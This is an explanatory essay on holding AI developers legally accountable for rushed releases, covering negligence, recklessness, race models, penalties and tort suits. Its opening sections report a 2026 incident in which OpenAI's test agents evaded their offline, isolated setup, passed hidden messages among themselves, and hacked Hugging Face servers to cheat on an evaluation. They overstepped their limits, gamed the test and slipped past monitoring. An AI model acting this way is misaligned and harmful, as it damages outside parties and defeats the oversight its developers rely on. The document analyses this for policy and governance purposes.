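# Holding AI developers and deployers accountable for reckless speed

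## What counts as reckless speed, and what accountability requires

Companies that build AI models mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model before deploying it. Reckless speed means developing or deploying an AI system while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that more time or care would have reduced. A company, or a person running it, can be held accountable by having to pay damages to someone the system hurt, pay a fine, obey a court order, stand trial, publish its test results, or wait for a public body to approve a release. In 2026, much of the American debate over these measures focused on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers.

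### The July 2026 incident

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full ability, it had left off safeguards that its public products carry. The models ran as agents, copies that each work through a long task independently with software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, datasets and code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, spread to dozens of them, and obtained limited private data. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, in which many of them faced problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out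 most of this activity, and GPT‑5.6 Sol carried out a smaller share.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI found out nine days after its agents first ran code on another company's servers.

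Warning signs had appeared earlier. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed some of the holes and testing resumed; OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not know of the agents' improvised message board. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later told Reuters that he had found OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, though he and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that the attempt got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May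 event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

Outside researchers examined part of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, but they state that no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions, except where noted. TheScope of the assignment limited them more. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents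 hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its own investigation process was out of scope. The public has to rely on the company's account and press reports for what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

OpenAI then slowed down in stages. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models (the most capable ones) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that pause and said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts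 of its development over safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to its suspicion that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the company's written plan for which risks it tests and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

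### Who was involved

OpenAI was both the developer, the company that trained the models, and the deployer, the party that puts a system to use, because it ran the models for its own purposes inside the company. There was no user who could have made a careless request, which makes the case simpler than most. OpenAI also ran the test itself instead of giving it to a contractor. In a similar incident, a Meta model got onto the internet and hacked an outside system because the independent company testing it had misconfigured something, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). When a contractor, a deployer and a user are all involved, each can blame the others.

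Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used several other people's accounts.

Executives set release dates and security budgets. Investors supply the money and gain if an early launch wins customers, but they rarely choose the launch date. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved (reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). If they are right, Altman, the best known of the three, may not have known the most about the risk.

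### Degrees of fault

American courts classify careless conduct by how careless a person was and what they knew at the time. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not anyone noticed the risk. California courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Other states define it differently, and some barely distinguish it from recklessness.

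The standard definition of recklessness is in section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that many states have drawn on. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Code in 1962. Under this definition, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, as well as that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

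Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault.

A hypothetical company plans six weeks of tests for a new agent but ships it after one week. A month later, the agent breaks into the computers of a customer's supplier and wipes the supplier's records. The harm is the same in every row below, and only the managers' knowledge and conduct change.

| What the managers knew and did | Label |
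|---|---|
| The test team had automated its work and finished all six weeks' worth of checks in one; an outside reviewer agreed | No fault; the company pays only under strict liability |
| Nobody asked what weeks two to six were for. A careful manager would have asked, and would have learned that the tests for break-outs came in week four | Negligence |
| Nobody opened even the first week's results, and nobody watched the agent after launch | Gross negligence |
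| The head of testing wrote that the agent had twice left its test environment in week one and might attack outside systems. The managers read this and shipped to keep the date | Recklessness |
| The managers read the same warning, but criminals were attacking hospitals through a flaw that the agent could close. They shipped to those hospitals alone, with staff watching every action | A conscious risk, arguably a justified one, so perhaps no fault at all |

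Strict liability would cover every row, and the supplier has lost its records whatever the managers were thinking. Senator Josh Hawley made roughly this case at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, when he argued that whoever makes a faulty product must pay for the harm it causes, as Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported. (A rule for faulty products still leaves the victim to show that the product was faulty.)

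The classification in the gross negligence row could be disputed, because those managers knew they had skipped five weeks of tests. A prosecutor would argue that nobody schedules five more weeks of testing without believing there is something left to find. The defence would answer that companies routinely trim test plans, that plans contain padding, and that not knowing whether a danger exists is different from knowing about one. The dispute is over whether deliberate ignorance of the results counts as disregard of what they would have shown. Civil courts have more room to find recklessness. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil injuries, it can be enough that the managers knew facts that would make the risk obvious to anyone in their place, provided the precaution was so small a burden relative to the danger that skipping it showed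 indifference.

Accountability for the loss also requires that skipping those five weeks of testing caused it. If the flaw would have surfaced only after five months of testing, cutting the plan short was careless but did not cause the loss.

### Applying the labels to OpenAI

OpenAI's own statements support a good part of a negligence argument. The company already had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not run them on its most dangerous tests, the evaluations in which it was asking agents to hack. That omission would help a plaintiff, especially since OpenAI says the monitoring it had in late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI had improved the monitors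 using what it learned from the investigation, and July's version might have caught less. Monitoring is also a real burden, since OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

Proving recklessness would require showing that someone in charge saw the danger. The New York Times viewed e-mails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster" on security. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched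 in late 2022. These claims remain allegations. Even if they are true, executives could have known that staff thought monitoring was inadequate without knowing that agents might well attack another company.

Deciding whose knowledge counts is also a problem. One team saw the message board in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who ran the response in July did not know about it. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness for a single person, and courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge.

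OpenAI's best defence is probably that the incident was the first of its kind. Courts find negligence where a company could foresee the harm, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that this could be hard to show when a model does something harmful for the first time. "You have the possibility of victims without perpetrators," he said in the article, which The Indian Express reprinted in early October 2026. Courts had largely not addressed the question by then, although a state attorney general and a nonprofit had taken OpenAI to court. The defence will be weaker in later cases, because OpenAI has itself called the incident a "warning shot" and no developer that skips the same precautions after August 2026 can easily claim surprise.

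### Speed, carelessness and self-interest

People who object to a launch often complain that the company moved fast, carelessly, and for its own gain. Of the three, only carelessness is ordinarily a legal wrong.

Speed alone does not harm anyone. The company in the table's first row shipped five weeks early and did nothing wrong, while a slow company can spend a year ignoring a flaw that its engineers reported in the first month. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI development means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, and that no fixed delay will do, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Many people object to the pace itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI had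 been developing "too fast". Legislators can address that objection by writing a minimum testing period into a statute, which would make speed unlawful in its own right. Without such a statute, speed matters in court as evidence. If a company cuts its own six-week plan to one week, the original plan is evidence that the company once thought the other five weeks were worthwhile and could have had them by waiting.

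A company that believes a rival will launch first has an obvious motive to hurry, but businesses normally act out of self-interest, so motive alone does not prove a breach. It can help show that managers noticed a risk and weighed it against something. It also bears on whether the risk was justifiable, since meeting a release date is a weaker reason to endanger strangers than protecting hospitals is. If someone answered a safety warning by emailing a launch schedule, that email would help a plaintiff on both points.

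Some crimes require intent, but negligence and recklessness don't. After OpenAI disclosed that its product had penetrated an Australian government system, an official there said that liability has to go back to the intent of a person or company. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Even if nobody at OpenAI wished Hugging Face harm, the company could still have been negligent or reckless.

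Developers' public warnings about their own technology are also evidence, and can help either side in a lawsuit. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter) depend on whether a company knew the danger and shipped anyway, and that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they knew. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour. But the warnings can also help the defence, since a company that spoke often about a danger and worked to reduce it looks less like one that disregarded it. Much will depend on what the company did between the warning and the launch.

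### What accountability requires

Calling conduct reckless has no effect unless somebody has the standing to make that judgement. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the definition that many later writers use. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or the public. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, but there must be a real possibility that the actor will face them.

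Much of what companies call accountability fails this demanding test. OpenAI's incident report gave a fairly detailed explanation, but the company didn't write it for a forum with the power to ask follow-up questions. The METR and Redwood investigators could ask questions and published a judgement, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and they had no power to impose consequences. OpenAI also briefed its own Safety and Security Committee. Such a committee may be able to question managers closely, but it belongs to the company it is judging.

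Bovens's definition raises most of the questions worth asking about any accountability mechanism. Who must answer, the developer, the contractor, the deployer, or a named executive? Whom must they answer to, and did the company choose that forum or does the forum have its powers regardless? What evidence can the forum get? A court can compel a company to hand over its e-mails, while readers of the company's blog see only what it chose to publish.

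When a company must give its account is a separate question, because Bovens mainly had in mind an account given after the conduct. That is soon enough for a broken toy, but an AI agent can cross into other companies' systems in a weekend. For such an agent, an account given after three years of litigation may be worth much less than one the company has to give before the test begins.

The last question is what happens if the answer is bad. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised it at the Senate hearing on 30 September, about the White House's new safety pledge, which several AI companies had signed the day before. The pledge's backers called it "morally binding", but Blumenthal said companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

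## How penalties change a developer's choice of pace

Managers who expect to pay for the harm a rushed model causes have a financial reason to test it for longer, so a penalty can change a launch date long before any court or regulator imposes it. How much longer they test depends on how much they expect to pay and how much each month of delay would cost them. Much of the cost of delay comes from competition.

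Suppose two companies are building similar models, and the managers of both would like three months of safety tests. If one company cuts its tests to two months, it launches first and takes customers from the other. The other company's managers expect this, so they cut to two months as well, and now each company has the same reason to cut to one. They still launch on the same day, as they would have with three months of tests, but both models are more dangerous. This can happen even if everyone involved sincerely wants to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off cooperating, but each believes it gains by defecting.

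### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same worry mathematically, as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

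A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety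 level of s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so its expected loss from the extra risk is smaller.

The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1. Each percentage is the chance that the race ends in disaster. The percentages show only the direction of each effect, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies.

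| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how rivals are doing reduces safety in this model. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes hardly any precautions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams mostly avoid. Development is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when e and µ are both low.

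More teams also make disaster more likely, except that extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a weak team then seldom wins. At µ = 10 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For five ignorant teams, halving e to 0.5 cuts it from 60% to 20%.

Leading developers in 2026 publish benchmark scores for nearly every release, so their situation is closest to the version of the model in which capabilities are public. That is an awkward result for people who want more openness. But the information in the model is about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues did not study the effects of publishing safety test results.

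The paper's model also leaves out penalties. A disaster harms the team that caused it exactly as much as it harms rivals with otherwise equal preferences. As an illustration that is not in the paper, we can add an extra loss F that only the responsible team bears. With no information, balancing gains against losses in the same way gives s = (F + µ(1 + F)/n)/(e + F). For five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, a penalty as large as the prize (F = 1) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%, assuming that every team faces the penalty.

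### Why drug companies don't race like this

Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive in older industries. Companies in those industries may still cut safety to the minimum, but most people find that minimum acceptable. AI companies face the same three pressures in weaker form. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the people harmed are not customers, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI.

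The paper also questions whether AI development has a finish line. Companies could instead be racing indefinitely to stay ahead, and being first may not be worth much. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and wait for the rules to become clear. Where the advantage of moving first is weak, companies have less reason to cut safety. The paper presents its own analysis as a pessimistic case, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

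"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety while competing in everything else: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose rivals don't reciprocate, small gains from neglecting safety when rivals are careful, and large shared losses if every company neglects it. A penalty that applies to every company mainly affects the fourth condition, because it reduces what a company gains by neglecting safety.

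The reply weakens the argument that developers are in a race where one winner takes everything. It has less force if the race is perpetual, because companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which does not include this pledge.

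Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

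Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Williams and Freund explain the reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

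The pledge had always been less binding than it looked, because an escape clause, which a later version broadened, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, it had always been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding. Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but adopts the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, which is how a team in the race model would behave. Williams and Freund thought an actual pause was unlikely even under the old policy, and on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse, and argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby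 harder for regulation.

The episode is limited evidence about racing, because most of that evidence is Anthropic's own explanation, and any company would rather blame its rivals than its budget. Two of the reasons it gave, the unclear tests and the anti-regulatory climate, would also matter to a developer with no close competitor. Still, keeping the pledge would have cost Anthropic money, and no outside body could penalise the company for dropping it, so it lost only some trust.

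Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for slowing down. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety requires and not to bend to business pressure. Whether this promise holds better than the 2023 pledge depends on what happens if the company breaks it.

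### How long a penalty makes a company wait

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the size of a penalty could affect a launch date. It does not estimate any real company's risk.

A company has a finished model and can delay its release by d months to do more safety work. Each month costs it v. If it releases immediately, the chance of serious harm is p0, and delay cuts that chance to p0·e^(−kd), where k measures how fast the safety work helps. If harm occurs, the company expects to pay S. (S is an average, so a 50% chance of paying $10bn counts as $5bn.)

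At any moment, another month of work costs v and reduces the expected payment at a rate of k·p0·S·e^(−kd) a month. The company keeps working while the saving is larger than the cost. The two become equal at

d = ln(k·p0·S/v)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, the company doesn't wait at all.

Suppose a company has assets of $900bn and each month of delay costs it $1bn (v). The chance of harm is 1% if it releases immediately (p0) and halves with about every 1.4 months of delay (k = 0.5). Even a day's delay is worthwhile only if the company expects that it would have to pay more than $200bn for the harm.

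| Harm | What the company expects if harm occurs | Expected payment S | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400bn | To pay the full cost | $400bn | 1.4 months |
| $400bn | A 50% chance of paying the full cost | $200bn | None |
| $400bn | A 50% chance of paying double | $400bn | 1.4 months |
| $4tn | To pay the full cost, if it could | $4tn | 6.0 months |
| $4tn | A 50% chance of losing all its assets | $450bn | 1.6 months |
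| $4tn | To lose all its assets for certain | $900bn | 3.0 months |

In the first case the harm is $400bn. A company that expected to pay all of it would wait 1.4 months, which is also the best delay for everyone if v includes all the costs of waiting. But victims may not be able to prove who caused their loss, or may settle for less than they lost. If the company thinks it has only a 50% chance of being held liable, it would release immediately. Doubling the award would make it wait 1.4 months again.

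The idea behind the doubling comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker argued that deterrence depends roughly on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a heavier penalty can make up for patchy enforcement. Courts can award more than the victim's loss through punitive damages, though they don't normally calculate them this way.

The company's beliefs about the risk matter as much as the size of the award. Managers who put the starting risk at 0.1% when it is 1% would wait only 1.4 months in the $4tn case, even if they expected to pay the full award. Anthropic's trouble in telling whether its models had crossed a threshold suggests that honest managers can misjudge this risk by a wide margin.

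The right delay also depends on k. If the company does no safety work during the delay, k is zero and waiting achieves nothing. Amodei set the same condition for his extra year or two, that developers use the time to advance alignment. If the work helps slowly, the right delay can be much longer. With k = 0.05, having to pay in full for a $4tn harm justifies a delay of about 14 months. Safety work can also fall behind. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic warned investors that using AI to speed up its own research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

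### When the harm is larger than the company

A harm of $4tn would justify six months of delay. But the company can lose at most $900bn, so with a 50% chance of being held liable, it waits only 1.6 months. Even if a court multiplied the award by ten, the company would wait no longer, because it still could not lose more than $900bn.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which showed that judgment-proof people have too little reason to prevent harm. Askell and colleagues suggested in a footnote that an AI company may also give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than it can pay.

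After 1.6 months of extra work, the chance of harm is still 0.44%, compared with 0.05% after six months. Releasing at 1.6 months instead of six saves the company $4.4bn in delay costs but leaves other people with about $16bn more in expected harm.

Better enforcement still helps when larger awards don't. If the company were certain to lose everything, it would wait 3.0 months. No payment after the event can get more than that out of it, since a company that has already lost its whole value can't lose more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points to a problem in the other direction: a company that expects a government bailout has less to fear than its balance sheet suggests. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the subject.)

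For deterrence, $900bn is roughly the right figure for a leading developer, because the owners would lose the value of their shares. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1tn on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Victims would collect much less. Anthropic held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, about 3% of a $4tn loss, and much of its market value consists of expected future profits that a disaster could wipe out.

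Insurance could fill some of the gap, but perhaps not for the largest harms. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Four advocacy groups filed the complaint against Anthropic and other developers that month.

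### The number of releases

The analysis so far covers only how long the company works on one model, but the company also chooses how many models to release and how widely to deploy them. Shavell distinguished how carefully someone does an activity from how much of it they do. Trout illustrates this with driving, where a person chooses both how cautiously to drive each mile and how many miles to drive. A careful driver who doubles their mileage still roughly doubles their number of accidents.

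In the $400bn case, the company does the right amount of extra work and then releases the model with a 0.5% chance of harm, which leaves an expected harm of $2bn. Suppose the release is worth $3bn before the $1.4bn cost of delay, so $1.6bn afterwards. The release loses $0.4bn once the risk to other people is included, so it shouldn't happen. But a company that is liable only for negligence owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so it goes ahead, and it may do the same with six more models that year. Under strict liability, the company would have to count the $2bn of expected harm as its own cost and reconsider the release, provided it could pay.

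### Fines and revenue

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test whether or not anyone gets hurt, so a much smaller penalty can work. In the $4tn case, the company gains about $2.6bn, after counting its own expected payments, by releasing after 1.6 months instead of six. A fine above $2.6bn for releasing early would therefore keep it waiting, or above $5.2bn if the regulator catches only half of offenders. The company can pay either fine. For liability to produce the same six-month wait with a 50% chance of payment, a court would have to collect $8tn.

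A regulator that requires a six-month delay has to know that six months is about right and when to lift the requirement. Liability leaves that judgement to the company, which usually understands its model better than the regulator does.

Actual fines are much smaller. Legislators have set some ceilings as a share of turnover and others as a fixed sum. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' turnover. A $1m fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

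A fine based on the previous year's turnover can also shrink relative to current revenue when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59bn, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. A 3% fine on that revenue, imposed in late 2026, would be about $138m, or roughly 18 hours of third-quarter revenue. At the illustrative v of $1bn a month, the fine would equal about four days of delay.

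Revenue is only a rough measure of what delay costs. Customers keep paying for the old models while they wait for the new one, and revenue is not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the same quarter. These points suggest that a month's delay costs far less than a month's revenue. But Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. A delay that slows such a company's growth could cost it much more than the sales it misses that month.

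### Rivals who escape the penalty

One objection to penalties is that if they make careful companies wait, careless or foreign ones may take the lead. The concerns about careless companies and foreign companies belong in different parts of the model.

A company that waits also loses business to its rivals, which raises v, its monthly cost of delay. Suppose each month of delay hands rivals $4bn on top of the original $1bn. Even if the company expected to pay the full $4tn, it would now wait 2.8 months instead of 6.0, and if it expected to pay only $450bn, it wouldn't wait at all. Six months is still the right delay, because business that moves from one company to another is mostly not a loss to society. If the rivals faced the same penalty, they would wait too, and the company would keep most of the $4bn. The risk of losing business is therefore a good reason to apply the penalty to the whole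 industry rather than to drop it.

The other worry is that the rival itself is more dangerous. In that case delay does create risk, and the model should count it. If each month of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a careless rival causes the $4tn harm, expected harm rises by $4bn a month. Adding this to the original $1bn again gives 2.8 months as the best delay. Not delaying would be best only if each month of waiting added nearly 0.5 percentage points, about half the company's starting risk. That is possible in a close race against a truly reckless company, but anyone who uses the argument should be able to explain why the number is so high. Anthropic gave no such number when it announced version 3.0.

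The argument also assumes that an early release by the careful company holds the careless one back. If the rival would release the same model on the same day anyway, hurrying only adds a second danger. Anthropic's version avoids this problem because it depends on a leading company's influence and research, but those are harder to measure, and a company with a stake in releasing early can more easily overrate them.

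How easily a foreign rival can escape a penalty depends on what triggers it. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer the lightest rules. A rule that applies to every model sold in a country removes much of the benefit of moving. Drug regulation already works this way, since foreign companies need permission to sell in the countries they export to. A rule on sales works badly against a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no property in the country for a court to seize. Only an agreement between governments would do much to restrain that developer.

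### Benefits that arrive late

Delay also holds back whatever good the model would do. Amodei, who in September asked the industry to slow down, gave a personal example in November when he recalled that his father died of a disease that later became curable, Hindustan Times reports. If a model would help researchers find a cure, six months of extra tests could mean that some people die before the cure arrives.

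The company's v leaves out most of this loss, because customers and patients often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Suppose those extra benefits are worth $3bn a month, so that delay costs society $4bn a month. The best delay then falls from 6.0 months to 3.2 when the potential harm is $4tn, and to zero when it is $400bn. A company made to pay in full for the $400bn harm would still wait 1.4 months, which is too long. The objection to heavy penalties is therefore serious for moderate harms but much weaker for the largest ones, where a judgment-proof company would still wait only 1.6 months.

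A disaster can delay benefits as well. Trout suggests that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, could damage the whole industry's reputation. If the public or its government then turned against AI for several years, patients would wait far longer for a cure than they would have waited for the tests.

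## Suing after harm: negligence and defective products

How much a developer expects to pay depends partly on whether victims can win in court. In the United States, victims mostly rely on state tort law, the law of civil injuries. They usually claim both that the company was negligent and that its product was defective. Matthew and Maria Raine did this after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, killed himself in April 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed that August, contains seven claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

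To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

### Duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally owes reasonable care to the people it might hurt, including strangers. A duty is harder to establish when a company is accused of failing to protect people from someone else. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in California over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. On 18 November 2026, the company told the federal court there that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

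The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a California case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did. A therapist is trained to judge threats and sees perhaps a few dozen patients, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom describe violence only because they are writing crime novels. Plaintiffs can avoid the comparison to therapists if they can show that the chatbot itself made the violence more likely, because a company owes a duty for risks it creates.

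### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L).

An extra month of testing rarely removes the whole risk, so P has to be how much that month would reduce the probability of harm. The imaginary company from the model of launch dates, for example, loses $1bn for each month of delay and might cause $400bn of harm. The chance of that harm starts at 1% and roughly halves every 1.4 months.

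| Extra month of testing | Chance of harm | Expected harm avoided (P × L) | Cost (B) | Is the month due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Falls from 1% to 0.61% | $1.57bn | $1bn | Yes |
| Second | Falls from 0.61% to 0.37% | $0.95bn | $1bn | No |
| Third | Falls from 0.37% to 0.22% | $0.58bn | $1bn | No |

Under the formula, the company is negligent if it skips the first month but not if it skips the second. Someone who multiplied the loss by all the remaining risk would overvalue the second month at $2.4bn and get the wrong answer, because about 60% of that risk would remain afterwards.

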